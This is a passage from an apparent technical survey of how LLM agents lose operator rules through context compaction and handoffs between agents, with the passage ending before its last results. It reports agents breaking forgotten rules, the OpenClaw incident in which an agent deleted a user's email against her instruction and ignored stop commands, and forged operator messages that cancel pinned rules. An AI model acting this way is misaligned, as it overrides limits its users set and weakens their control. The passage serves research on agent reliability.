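The agent in the earlier example, which starts with 8,000 tokens and adds 700 at each step, has a context of 288,000 tokens after 400 steps. That fits easily in a million-token window, but the harness has sent about 59 million tokens in total. If the harness replaced the history with a 2,000-token summary after every 100 steps, the total would be about 18 million, including what the model reads to write the summaries. *Paritok-4B* (2026), which presents a tool for compressing coding agents' contexts, attributes most of these agents' token use to file contents and tool outputs that the harness keeps resending. Long inputs also take longer to process. *Context Discipline and Performance Correlation* (2026) timed two older open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen1.5-14B, and found that processing time rose non-linearly with input length.

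Models also use long inputs less well than short ones. The best-known early evidence is *Lost in the Middle*, published in 2024 by Nelson Liu and colleagues, who moved the relevant passage to different places in the input. According to *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026), accuracy was highest when the passage was at the beginning or end and fell by more than 30 per cent when it was in the middle. Those tests used models such as GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 1.3. In July 2025 the company Chroma published *Context Rot*, which reported that performance falls as the input grows, even when the relevant information is present. The title has become a common name for the effect.

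More recent models still show a decline, but its size varies greatly. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 26 models on questions about documents. Between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, the median model lost 10.4 percentage points of accuracy. The Llama 3.1 and 3.3 models that the study highlights lost more than 25 points, while one model lost none. Most models also invented more answers about things not in the documents.

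In *ATLAS*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models, including several frontier models from the first half of 2026, at lengths of up to a million tokens. They measured eight abilities, including finding information, combining scattered facts and understanding code. For most abilities, they averaged each model's scores over a range of lengths, giving more weight to the longer ones.

| Model | Score, 8,000 to 128,000 tokens | Score, 8,000 to 1 million tokens | Relative loss |
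|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.1 | 70.5 | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.6 | 67.8 | 9.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8 | 68.5 | 12.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 71.6 | 59.1 | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.7 | 58.2 | 21.0% |
| GLM-4.7, without reasoning | 39.9 | 15.8 | 60.5% |

The average loss over all 26 models was 24.3 per cent. The researchers cut out the middle of any input that exceeded a model's window, so some of the largest losses come partly from text that the model never received, which raises the average. But a third of the overall score comes from tests with no length control. That third is the same in both columns, so it makes the decline look smaller.

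An overall score can also obscure a large loss in one ability. On a test that hides eight linked items in a long text, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85.0 up to 128,000 tokens and 49.7 when the range extended to a million. It still scored 98.3 over the full range on learning a task from examples in the input. An agent might therefore keep following the pattern of its earlier work but fail to find a particular line in it. GPT-5.5 was the newest model in the comparison, so these results may not hold for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

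### A toy model of dilution

A small calculation shows why a fact might become harder to use as a context grows. Suppose, as in the earlier account of old and new values, that each token's share of attention is proportional to e raised to its score. One token carries the needed fact and has score s. The other N tokens are irrelevant and have score 0, so each contributes e^0 = 1. The share of attention that goes to the needed token is then

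w = e^s / (e^s + N).

With s = 10, e^s is about 22,000, and the share falls as follows.

| Irrelevant tokens (N) | Share going to the needed token |
|---:|---:|
| 10,000 | 0.69 |
| 100,000 | 0.18 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 |

The needed token has the same score in every row, and its share falls only because there are more other tokens. To keep a share of 0.69 among a million tokens, its score would have to rise from 10 to about 14.6.

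The toy model leaves out most of what a real model does. A real model has many attention heads, and a single one that picks out the right token can be enough. The toy model gives every irrelevant token a score of zero, but in a real model a line that resembles the needed one, such as the timeout limit for a different service, competes far more strongly than a line about something else. The formula does not include position, so it cannot produce the dip in the middle that the 2024 tests found. It also leaves out reasoning, in which a model can copy a fact from far back into its latest text and work from the copy. The share in the table falls by a factor of about 32, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 8.5 per cent of its score in ATLAS, so good models evidently make up for most of this dilution.

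### What the harness does during compaction

*Slipstream* (2026) describes the usual sequence. The agent pauses, a language model writes a summary of the history, the harness replaces the history with the summary, and the agent resumes. The model that runs the agent often writes the summary too.

The details decide what survives. In *RECAP* (2026), the harness adds an instruction to the end of the conversation telling the model to write a handoff summary for another agent. The summary should cover progress and key decisions, important constraints and observations, the remaining steps, and any data needed to continue. The model may not call tools while it writes. The harness then builds a new context from the original task prompt, the summary and the most recent step. In the notation used earlier, it replaces

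C_t = (p, a_1, o_1, ..., a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})

with

C'_t = (p, S, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1}),

where S is the summary. Any standing rule in the prompt p is safe, because p comes through unchanged. A rule that the operator added at step 40 now depends on S.

Other harnesses keep less after compaction. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied OpenCode, an open-source coding harness. After compaction, its context contains the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue. The summary replaces even the operator's own request, so a rule the operator stated at the start survives only if the summary repeats it.

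Summarizing is one of several ways to shorten an agent's history. Suppose an operator asks an agent to raise the timeout in 30 services to the maximum given in limits.md, and to ask before touching the payments service. The agent has finished 22 services when its context window is nearly full and the harness has to shorten the history.

| Method | What the model receives next | The limit in limits.md | The payments rule |
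|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Only the most recent messages | Lost, until the agent reads the file again | Lost, unless the harness protects the opening request |
| Removal of old tool observations | All messages and tool calls, with a placeholder for each old result | Lost, until the agent reads the file again | Kept |
| Summary | Fixed instructions and the summary, sometimes with the original request or the last few steps | Kept if the summary includes it | Kept if the summary includes it or the harness keeps the request |
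| Fresh start from written notes | A new session with fixed instructions and a file of notes | Kept if the notes include it | Kept if the notes include it |

Truncation requires the least computation and removes text regardless of its content. Removing old tool observations requires little more, and the agent can often recover what was removed because the tool call stays in the history and shows which file to read again. This works less well when a result cannot be reproduced, such as the output of a test on code that has since changed. Salle and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which agents using this method solved as many programming problems as those using summaries, at lower cost, though over much shorter sessions than in Salle and colleagues' own work.

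Notes used to start a new session are similar in content to a summary, but the operator can read them and add the payments rule before the session begins. An automatic summary normally takes effect without anyone reading it. The notes can still leave things out, and they go out of date like any other stored text.

### Errors in the summary itself

The model that writes the summary has to read the same long history that made compaction necessary. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that a model asked to compress 96,000 tokens attends poorly to the whole and produces short, inconsistent summaries. Compacting earlier avoids this but means compacting more often.

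*Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out that an agent cannot detect an error in a summary from the summary alone, because the text that would reveal it is gone. Prose summaries also tend to drop the source of each statement. For example, "The limit is 60" reads the same whether it came from limits.md, the operator or a guess. The paper proposes a rival method, which is a motive for stressing these weaknesses, but both follow directly from how summaries work.

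Summaries can add material as well as lose it. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) examined 29 compaction prompts from widely used agent systems and found that most ask for decisions and next steps. The resulting summaries contained plans, and much of this reasoning had no basis in what the tools had returned. After compaction, the agent cannot tell such a plan from an established fact. Most of the failed runs in the study followed a specific entry in a summary. The paper proposes comparing each new summary with the history while the history is still available, and deleting unsupported entries.

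### Progress survives better than rules

Salle and colleagues tested how much compaction matters in long tasks. They ran four models in OpenCode on three benchmarks: reproducing a research paper's code, rebuilding a command-line program without its source, and training a small language model. They varied the threshold for compaction from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At the lowest threshold, the two GPT models that account for most of the reported results averaged 15 to 28 compactions per run.

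The point at which compaction began made no measurable difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller window, scored 0.38 on the research-paper benchmark when compaction began at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 when it began at 260,000 or later. It was less affected on the other two benchmarks.

The researchers also tested four variations on the standard method, in which the agent's own model writes the summary, and none did better. Removing old tool outputs before summarising gave similar results. Leaving the model's earlier reasoning out of the material to be summarised lowered GPT-5.4's score on the research-paper benchmark from 0.59 to 0.43 but did not hurt the other two models. Having the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 write the summaries lowered GPT-5.4's score by the same amount and GPT-5.3-Codex's from 0.38 to 0.18, while the change in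 Opus 4.6's score was within the margin of error.

Saving the full history to a file and noting its location in the summary did not help either, perhaps because an agent has to suspect that something is missing before it looks for it. These comparisons used a handful of tasks with two runs each, so they can reveal only large effects.

Salle and colleagues attribute the steady scores to the benchmarks, in which the goal never changes and the agent's work is saved on disk. After a compaction, the agent can read its own files to see where it had got to, but those files don't show what it was told not to do. The opening message of the program-rebuilding task tells the agent not to copy the original program, not to use the internet and to write an original implementation. Another model checked which of these three rules each summary still stated, and its results closely matched those of a human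 who checked 110 summaries.

| Model | Summaries missing all three rules | Summaries missing at least one | Average number missing, out of 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 43% | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 25% | 90% | 1.76 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 80% | 99% | 2.73 |

Rules were lost even though the summarising prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. Losses built up because each summary drew on the one before it and nothing restored a lost rule. On average, 0.92 rules were missing after the first compaction, 1.93 after the tenth and 2.65 after the thirtieth. Part of that rise may come from the mix of models, since Opus 4.6, which kept the most rules, compacted less often and so contributed fewer of the later summaries.

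The study does not show that losing the rules made agents break them, because the agents that cheated had begun before the first compaction. Salle and colleagues suggest that the cheating could even have caused the rules to be lost, since a model in the middle of a forbidden action has little reason to restate the rule against it.

They also looked at 44 real coding sessions between people and Claude Code, which contained 269 instructions still in force when a compaction occurred. The summaries kept 81 per cent of these instructions, but dropped 6.2 per cent of those about what to build, 35.9 per cent of those about how to work (such as pausing for review between phases), and 36.8 per cent of those about what to leave alone.

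*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) found much heavier losses. It inserted such side instructions into long sessions, varying their wording and position, and in one set of tests no more than 28.6 per cent survived. The two studies used different models, instructions and prompts for summarising, so neither figure is a general rate. Many instructions in the real sessions described the product itself, and these are the easiest to keep.

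### Measuring what happens once a rule is gone

The preprint *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested whether losing a rule changes what an agent does. Each test is a single session that begins with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, followed by a long series of harmless tasks. The agent is then asked to do something the rule forbids, such as send a contract to an outside lawyer. It has everything it needs to carry out the request and must answer with one tool call. A program checks that call, for example by looking at the recipient's address, so the count of violations doesn't depend on anyone's judgement.

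Five of the nine tasks use organisational rules, which forbid something that would be normal and helpful elsewhere. The other four use safety norms, which models often follow without being told to. The last column gives the average rise in violations across seven models when the harness compacted the history before the forbidden request.

| Forbidden action | Kind of rule | Rise in violations (percentage points) |
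|---|---|---:|
| Sending an email in a language other than English | Organisational | 67 |
| Emailing someone outside the company | Organisational | 62 |
| Sending a status report by email | Organisational | 43 |
| Making a purchase above $100 | Organisational | 43 |
| Deploying outside the approved region | Organisational | 33 |
| Deleting data in a production database | Safety norm | 14 |
| Reading a private login key | Safety norm | 10 |
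| Disclosing a customer's social security number | Safety norm | 0 |
| Switching off audit logging | Safety norm | 0 |

The average rise was 50 points for the organisational rules and 6 for the safety norms. Training had already made the models reluctant to leak a social security number, so losing the written rule changed little. But they could not have learned from training that this company sends its status reports through another channel. A safety test built from well-known dangers would therefore miss most of the problem.

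The main experiment had 1,323 episodes: seven models in seven conditions, with three runs of each task. Four of the conditions appear below.

| Violations (%) | No rule given | Rule in full context | After compaction | Rule re-inserted after compaction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 37 | 0 | 59 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 48 | 0 | 59 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56 | 0 | 41 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
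| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **All seven** | **47** | **0** | **30** | **0** |

Compaction raised violations from 0 to 30 per cent overall. For comparison, agents that had never received the rule did what it forbade 47 per cent of the time. Chen notes that DeepSeek committed more violations after compaction than with no rule at all, and suggests that the summary made the pending request look routine. The difference was 16 violations against 10, with 27 episodes in each condition, and could be chance. The evidence for the overall effect is stronger. A larger run with five of the models found a rise of 37 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 31 to 43.

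### Whether the rule survived

Chen then used a separate language model to judge whether the summary still conveyed the rule in compacted episodes from five of the models. Agents violated the rule in none of the 90 episodes where it survived and in 38 per cent of the 315 where it did not. Some of these episodes included material added to the context for the test to make the loss more likely. Text that an agent takes in from outside can affect what a summary leaves out, which is one of the risks of handling untrusted input.

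Judging whether a rule survived is less clear-cut than checking a tool call. When three other models scored 81 episodes, pairs of judges agreed in only 62 to 83 per cent of cases, and one judge marked every rule as lost. The majority verdict still gave a similar split, with no violations in the 18 episodes where the rule survived and violations in 40 per cent of the 63 where it did not.

Long or confusing sessions could produce this correlation by causing both the loss and the violation, so Chen tested GLM-5.1 with and without the rule. GLM-5.1 never broke the rule when it had the whole history of 5,900 tokens. It broke the rule 60 per cent of the time when it had a summary from which Chen had removed the rule. Violations fell to zero when Chen put the rule back into the same summary, which shows that the missing text caused them, at least in short sessions.

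The finding of no violations in full context may not hold in much longer sessions. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) tracked compliance with several rules over 25 turns. Qwen 3.5 397B's compliance with one prohibition fell from 60 per cent at turn 5 to 10 per cent at turn 25, although it still followed the other four at least 93 per cent of the time. Chen reports that the paper attributes the drop to diluted attention, not to deletion of the rule. A rule can therefore fail while it is still in the context, and re-inserting it may then help less.

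### Who writes the summary, and where the rule was

In the main experiment, each model summarised its own history, so GLM-5.1's perfect record could have come from careful summaries or from careful behaviour. To separate the two, Chen used the five organisational tasks and had one model write the summary and another act on it.

| Violations (%) | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
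| DeepSeek writes the summary | 93 | 53 | 33 |
| GLM writes the summary | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude writes the summary | 60 | 53 | 47 |

GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 53 per cent of episodes when it worked from DeepSeek's summaries, so most of its apparent caution came from its own summaries. Chen's conclusion that the summariser, not the agent, drives the failure is a little too strong, because with DeepSeek's summaries the rate still ranged from 33 to 93 per cent depending on which model acted. Each rate comes from only 15 episodes, but the difference between GLM's summaries and the others is too large to dismiss. A harness that hands summarising to a cheaper model can therefore change how well the main model follows rules.

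The rule's position in the context matters just as much. Chen gave three models the same organisational rules through four channels and then compacted the history.

| Channel carrying the rule | Rise in violations after compaction (percentage points) |
|---|---:|
| System message | 0 |
| Standing instruction from the user | 50 |
| Memory entry | 45 |
| Tool output | 33 |

The system message was safe because the harness did not compact it. Rules in a user's instruction did worst, even though that is the most natural place for an operator to put them.

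The method of shortening also affected the violation rate. Keeping only recent messages led to violations in 38 per cent of episodes, and model-written summaries led to violations in 26 per cent. Keeping the oldest turn along with the latest ones led to none, because the rule was in the oldest turn. This method would not protect a rule that the operator added halfway through.

### How much depends on aggressive compaction

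Chen set a tight word limit for the summaries so that they could not copy the history, and the 30 per cent figure comes from that setting. With a limit of 300 words, 88 per cent of the rules survived and agents broke them in 7 per cent of episodes. With a limit of 15 words, 23 per cent survived and agents broke them in 28 per cent. For DeepSeek alone, violations rose from 20 to 65 per cent between the same two limits.

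A harness that allows a summary of a page or more should lose fewer rules at each compaction than the main experiment did. Chen replies that developers are under pressure to compact aggressively, and cites reports of compaction starting at only 5,000 to 20,000 tokens. Repeated compaction also increased violations, which rose from zero to 78 per cent over four rounds in a further test. The results for GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 in OpenCode, where the limits were far more generous, suggest that a larger allowance alone doesn't ensure that rules survive.

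Chen also tested the context managers of existing agent frameworks, with 20 episodes each. With LangMem's summariser, DeepSeek broke the rules in 95 per cent of episodes and GLM-5.1 in 70 per cent, though GLM-5.1 had followed every rule in the main experiment. A component of Microsoft's AutoGen that keeps only recent messages always dropped the rule, and DeepSeek then broke it every time.

### Putting rules back after each compaction

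Chen proposes a remedy called Constraint Pinning, in which the harness copies the rules into a separate store that compaction cannot change. After every compaction, the harness inserts the rules again word for word and checks that the new context contains them. The summariser stays the same. The rules in the experiment took up about 47 tokens, less than half a per cent of a 10,000-token history.

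With pinning, none of the seven models broke a rule. Agents still followed a rule placed among 15 irrelevant ones. They completed 99 per cent of permitted actions, such as emailing a colleague inside the company or buying something under the limit. They completed 90 per cent when the rule was somewhere in the full history, so pinning did not make them refuse more. Putting the rules in the system message prevented violations equally well, but an operator cannot always edit that message.

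Pinning works only for rules that someone can state and quote, such as "Don't action this until I've looked", and not for an understanding built up over an hour of corrections. Something also has to recognise which of the operator's messages are standing rules, because pinning protects only the rules that the harness copies into the store. The most serious weakness is that agents may obey a forged cancellation. When a recent message falsely claimed to come from the operator and cancelled the pinned rules, agents broke them in 17 per cent of episodes. Labelling the rules as the operator's own lowered this to 10 per cent. The harness needs a way to accept genuine changes from the operator, but the model cannot verify who wrote a piece of text by reading it. Chen concludes that such changes should reach the agent through a channel outside the context.

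### The OpenClaw inbox incident

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, posted that an agent had started deleting her email against her instructions (posts reproduced on Willison's weblog, 2026). She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, in her case a Mac mini. She had asked it to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to".

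The agent began deleting messages in bulk. A screenshot of the chat shows Yue asking at 6:00 pm what it was doing, telling it not to do that at 6:01, and telling it to stop at 6:02 and 6:03, while it kept issuing commands. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and ended the processes there, which worked because it did not depend on the chat. The number of emails lost is uncertain. The agent later put it in the hundreds, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent attempted to delete emails.

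Yue blamed compaction. The same request had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she said that "during the compaction, it lost my original instruction". The incident database also attributes this explanation to her. It fits the research closely, since the rules that summaries drop most often are those given in chat about what not to do. *Lost in Context Compaction* recreated the situation and got the same result. The agent followed a similar instruction at first. Compaction then removed the instruction and restated the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. When the user asked the agent to continue, it deleted ten emails without approval. The test shows that compaction can cause this behaviour, but not that it did so in Yue's case.

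Other details leave room for doubt about the cause. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue's reply to someone who suspected that other instructions had told the agent to be proactive. Yue said that she had deleted all the ones she could find but might have missed something, and that she had not yet worked this part out. The loss of the original instruction also does not explain why the agent carried on after new messages told it to stop. This is a guess, but the harness may not have passed those messages to the model until the commands had finished.

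An agent's claim to remember something is weak evidence of what it could see earlier. After the deletions, Yue asked the agent whether it remembered her telling it not to act without approval. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* quotes the reply, which began "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." Taken literally, this contradicts her account that the agent had lost the instruction, but her question restated the rule and described the deletions, so the model could have written that answer whether or not the original message was still in its context.

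The agent also reported that it had saved the rule in its memory file, MEMORY.md. Tom's Hardware notes in *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* that this file's contents survive compaction. But the harness must still load the file into the context, and in Chen's tests, compaction removed rules given as memory entries almost as often as rules given in chat.

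## Handing a task from one agent to another

A handoff is like compaction, except that the shortened history goes to a different agent, which starts without the rest. Most often, a lead agent delegates part of its task to a subagent. The lead agent must decide what the subagent needs before either of them has seen that part of the work.

### One delegation, step by step

*AOrchestra* (2026), which presents a system for creating subagents during a task, describes each delegation by four parts: an instruction, the context selected for the subagent, the tools it may use and the model that runs it. The instruction and the selected context make up the brief. In the notation used earlier, the lead agent's action a_t is a tool call that contains a brief b. The subagent then builds a context of its own,

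C^sub_k = (b, a_1, o_1, ..., a_{k-1}, o_{k-1}),

and finishes with a report r. The report becomes the observation o_t in the lead agent's context, while the subagent's own actions and observations stay out of it.

In the earlier example, the task is to raise the timeout in 30 services, and the agent must ask before touching the payments service. The lead agent has finished 22 services and delegates the other eight.

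| Stage | What the lead agent cannot see | What the subagent cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| The lead agent writes the brief | Which details the subagent will turn out to need | Everything, as it has not started |
| The subagent works | The files it opens, the errors it meets and the choices it makes | The operator's request, the lead agent's reasons and the work of other subagents, unless the brief includes them |
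| The report comes back | Any evidence that the report leaves out | What the lead agent does with the report |

If the brief reads "raise the timeout in the remaining eight services to 60", the subagent will edit the payments service without asking and accurately report that all eight are done. The lead agent still has the payments rule in its context and may notice the problem, but only after the edit.

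Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes problems caused by vague briefs. Given an instruction like "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent looked into the 2021 car chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Anthropic concluded that a brief needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) adds the actions the subagent may take, the criteria for success, and when it should stop and report uncertainty. The payments rule belongs among the permitted actions.

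A brief can also pass on what has already failed. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a project to produce machine-checked proofs. The lead agent can attach a list of statements known to be false, with counterexamples, so that the next agent does not try to prove them.

The lead agent could send its whole context instead of choosing what to pass on. Claude Code can do this by starting a "fork", a subagent that inherits everything in the context. *AOrchestra* compared three options on 50 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of general research and file-handling tasks. Subagents scored 86 per cent when they received only an instruction, 84 per cent when they inherited the full context, and 96 per cent when they received a selection from it. These averages don't match the paper's own breakdown by difficulty, which works out at 84, 84 and 92 per cent. Based on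 the breakdown, selecting the context produced four more correct answers out of 50 than either alternative, in a test run by the people who built the system.

### What a chain of handoffs loses

Small losses add up when a task passes through several agents. Suppose it has n requirements, each survives a handoff with probability p, and all the losses are independent. The probability that all n survive k handoffs is then p^(nk). For 20 requirements and p = 0.95:

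| Handoffs | Requirements left, on average | Chance that all 20 are left |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 19.0 | 36% |
| 2 | 18.1 | 13% |
| 3 | 17.1 | 5% |

After three handoffs, the list of 20 requirements still looks nearly complete, so the missing ones are hard to notice. For a 90 per cent chance of keeping all 20, each requirement would need about a 99.8 per cent chance of surviving each handoff.

Real losses are rarely independent. If the requirements sit in one file that an agent either passes on or forgets, they are all kept or all lost. The chance of keeping all 20 through three handoffs is then 0.95^3, or 86 per cent, and the chance of losing all of them is 14 per cent. Survival can also depend on the previous handoff. If a requirement that gets through once always gets through again, perhaps because it is now in a numbered list, the chance of keeping all 20 stays at 36 per cent after the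 first handoff. The chance also stays at 36 per cent if every agent writes its handoff from the original list, because one agent's omissions then don't affect the next handoff.

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) tested how much access to the original history helps, using 56 small text games whose hidden rules fit into a 300-character note. A single agent played eight rounds and kept its whole history. This was compared with a chain of eight agents that played one round each, where each agent after the first received only a 300-character note from the one before. All six models learned less in the chain. For four of them, the eighth agent did about as well as the single agent had done after four rounds, and the other two did worse.

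Two more conditions separated the causes. These are GPT-6.1 Sol's scores in rounds five to eight, on the ten games where its chain lost the most.

| What the agent has from earlier rounds | Score (out of 5) |
|---|---:|
| A note written from the previous note and one round | 1.65 |
| A note of the same length written from the full record | 3.47 |
| The full record | 4.29 |
| Its own history, having played every round | 4.24 |

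A new agent with the full record did as well as the one that had played throughout, so changing agents did not itself lower the score. In the ten worst games, writing each note from the previous one caused 70 per cent of the loss, and fitting the full record into 300 characters caused the rest. The 70 per cent is probably exaggerated by the choice of the worst games. Over all 56 games, writing from the full record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 points lost, or about 61 per cent. In the ten worst games of GPT-5.6 Terra, a weaker model, writing each note from the previous one caused 40 per cent of the loss.

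Liu attributes the loss to what each writer had understood. An observation that makes sense only beside another from a later round looks unimportant at first, so the writer leaves it out and the next agent can't make the connection. Asking for evidence or a ledger of open questions barely helped, but longer notes helped because they had room for observations as well as conclusions. The games are artificial, and Liu does not claim that losses of this size occur in real work. Liu showed the writer the record directly, whereas Salle and colleagues' agents had to decide to look. This difference may explain why Salle and colleagues found no benefit in telling an agent where its full history was saved.

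### When a requirement turns into a remark

A handoff can mention a requirement but make it sound optional. The calculation misses this because it treats a requirement as either present or lost. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a reviewer reports that a document can't leave the company without security approval, which is missing. The handoff describes the approval as a formality that should not hold up the deadline. The next agent acknowledges that approval is missing and asks to send the document anyway.

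Sun and colleagues ran 1,296 such episodes with simulated office tasks. When the handoff stated the obstacle plainly, no agent took the forbidden action. When it left the approval for someone later in the chain to deal with, agents took that action in 60.8 per cent of episodes. After several rounds of compression, 97.2 per cent of handoffs had lost or weakened the requirement, and agents took the forbidden action in 31.9 per cent of episodes. The researchers built these distortions into the test and told the acting agent that caveats need not stop it. The results therefore show that weakened wording can lead agents to take a forbidden action, but they don't measure how often such wording occurs in ordinary handoffs.

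### Cognition and Anthropic in 2025

In June 2025 two companies published opposing advice on whether to divide work among agents. One was Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, its co-founder Yan (2025) described a hypothetical lead agent that splits up the work of copying Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between green pipes. One subagent misunderstands and builds a background like that of Super Mario Bros., while the other builds a bird that moves nothing like the original. Sending both subagents the operator's request might not prevent this, because in real work the request develops over many messages and the lead agent has read files before dividing up the work. Yan therefore advised developers to share full traces between agents.

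Full traces do not solve the problem if the subagents work at the same time. Two subagents can both know everything that happened before the split and still choose different visual styles, because neither sees what the other is doing. Every edit involves small, unrecorded decisions like this. Yan's default was a single agent working through the task in order. For very long tasks, he proposed a separate model to compress the history, but said the compression was hard to get right. In an interview, *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems*, he added that good collaborators keep track of what the others know, and that models could not yet do this well.

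Anthropic described a research system the next day. A lead agent plans the work and starts three to five subagents, which search in parallel and return condensed findings. The lead agent combines these and can start more subagents if something is missing, and a final agent adds the citations. The lead agent saves its plan outside the context in case the harness truncates its history. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, the system did 90.2 per cent better than Opus 4 alone on an internal test. When asked for the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, the system divided up the companies and found the answers, while the single agent ran its searches one at a time and failed.

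That comparison did not control for token use. Anthropic reports that single agents use about four times as many tokens as a chat and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so the multi-agent system probably used nearly four times as many as the single agent it beat. In a separate analysis of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, token use alone explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance. The gain may come as much from the extra tokens as from the separate contexts, and Anthropic says such systems work mainly because they use enough tokens.

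The two companies disagreed less than the title of Yan's post suggests. Anthropic said its design was a poor fit for tasks in which all agents need the same context or there are many dependencies between agents, including most coding. Yan accepted subagents that only answer questions, as Claude Code's usually did at the time. Subagents can run overlapping searches without much harm, but their edits to the same program have to work together. Anthropic also found that details get lost when a lead agent retells what subagents report. It recommends that subagents save long results to files and pass on a reference, so that later agents can read the original.

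### Cognition's account in 2026

Ten months later, Yan (2026) reported in *Multi-Agents* that Cognition now used several agents on one task, though he still saw little real use of agents that write code in parallel. In the designs that worked, only one agent made changes, and the others contributed advice or criticism. How much context those other agents received depended on their job.

Devin Review checks the code that Devin writes. It found an average of two bugs in each proposed set of changes, and about 58 per cent of them were severe. Cognition found that the reviewer worked best when it started without any of the coding agent's context, and Yan gives two main reasons. First, without the specification, the reviewer has to work out what the code does by reading it, so it can question things the coding agent accepted, such as an insecure design that the user had asked for. Second, the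 reviewer's context is short, because it starts from the changes and looks up only what it needs, while the coding agent's context is full of command output and abandoned ideas after hours of work.

These are a company's figures for its own product, and Yan gives no numbers for reviewers that did share context. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) supports the main point. A review in a fresh session found more than repeated reviews in the session that had produced the work, although the two conditions also differed in the language of the review. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), however, reviewing its own draft helped GPT-5.5 but not Claude Opus 4.7, perhaps because Opus had already checked its work more thoroughly while writing.

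A reviewer without context also raises false alarms. In the timeout task, it would find 29 services set to 60 and one, the payments service, still at 30, and might report that as an oversight. Someone who knows the payments rule has to reject that finding. Cognition leaves this to the coding agent, which compares the reviewer's findings with what the user asked for.

When Cognition let a smaller model consult a stronger one, it found it best to send the stronger model the smaller one's full context, because the smaller model could not judge which parts mattered. That context still lacks any file the smaller model never opened. The stronger model should then tell the smaller one to read the file and send its question again, but models tend to guess instead. The arrangement worked well between two strong models, but Cognition's own SWE-1.5 was too weak to judge when to consult the stronger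 model or what question to send.

Cognition also has lead agents that divide up large jobs. These agents tended to give overly detailed instructions about code they did not know well. They also assumed that their subagents shared their context, which leads an agent to leave things out of the brief, as an operator does when they misjudge what an agent knows. Subagents did not pass discoveries to one another unless developers did extra work to enable it. Even when agents communicate, they may not pool what each of them knows.

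### Slack's shared record

The agents in Slack's system for investigating security alerts share some context, but not full traces. Slack's *Streamlining Security Investigations with Agents* describes three roles: a Director that decides what to ask, four Experts that search different data sources, and a Critic that checks what the Experts report. The Director questions all four Experts at first, and later picks one at a time. The agents pass no message history from one call to the next. Instead, they rely on three shared documents, according to Slack's *Managing context in long-run agentic applications*.

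| Document | Written by | Contents | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal | Director | Decisions, observations, findings, questions, actions and hypotheses, each with its time and round | Every agent |
| Review | Critic | The Experts' findings, each scored for credibility | Director, and the Critic when it writes the Timeline |
| Timeline | Critic | The most plausible order of events, with up to three important gaps | Director, and the Critic in the next round |

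Slack argues against sharing either too little or too much between agents. Agents that see none of each other's work produce a disjointed investigation, while agents that see everything tend to confirm each other's existing conclusions. In one investigation, an Expert agent concluded that a process handled its credentials securely. The Critic checked the evidence and found a credential exposed in the command line, and the Director redirected the investigation.

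The Critic can open any tool call that an Expert cites and read the original output, so its scores do not depend only on the Expert's account. It rated 37.7 per cent of 170,000 findings as trustworthy and 25.8 per cent as less than plausible. These scores are a model's judgement, and Slack does not report how often people agree with them. They suggest that a lead agent would take in many weak claims if it accepted every report.

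An example from Slack shows why the documents complement each other. The Journal records that all four Experts considered an alert about a kernel module a false alarm. The Timeline reaches the same conclusion but notes that one analyst had searched with the wrong field name, which weakens the independent confirmation. The Timeline can also be unreliable, because the Critic writes each version partly from the last, as the agents in Liu's chain did. The Review limits the resulting errors by returning to the evidence, but Slack has published no comparison with other designs.

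### What a handoff record needs

KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, measured how much a written record helps. They interrupted a coding agent at 181 points in 75 programming tasks and had another agent take over the half-changed code. The results below are for a small open model, Qwen3.6-27B, taking over from another copy of itself. An event is one action or one tool observation.

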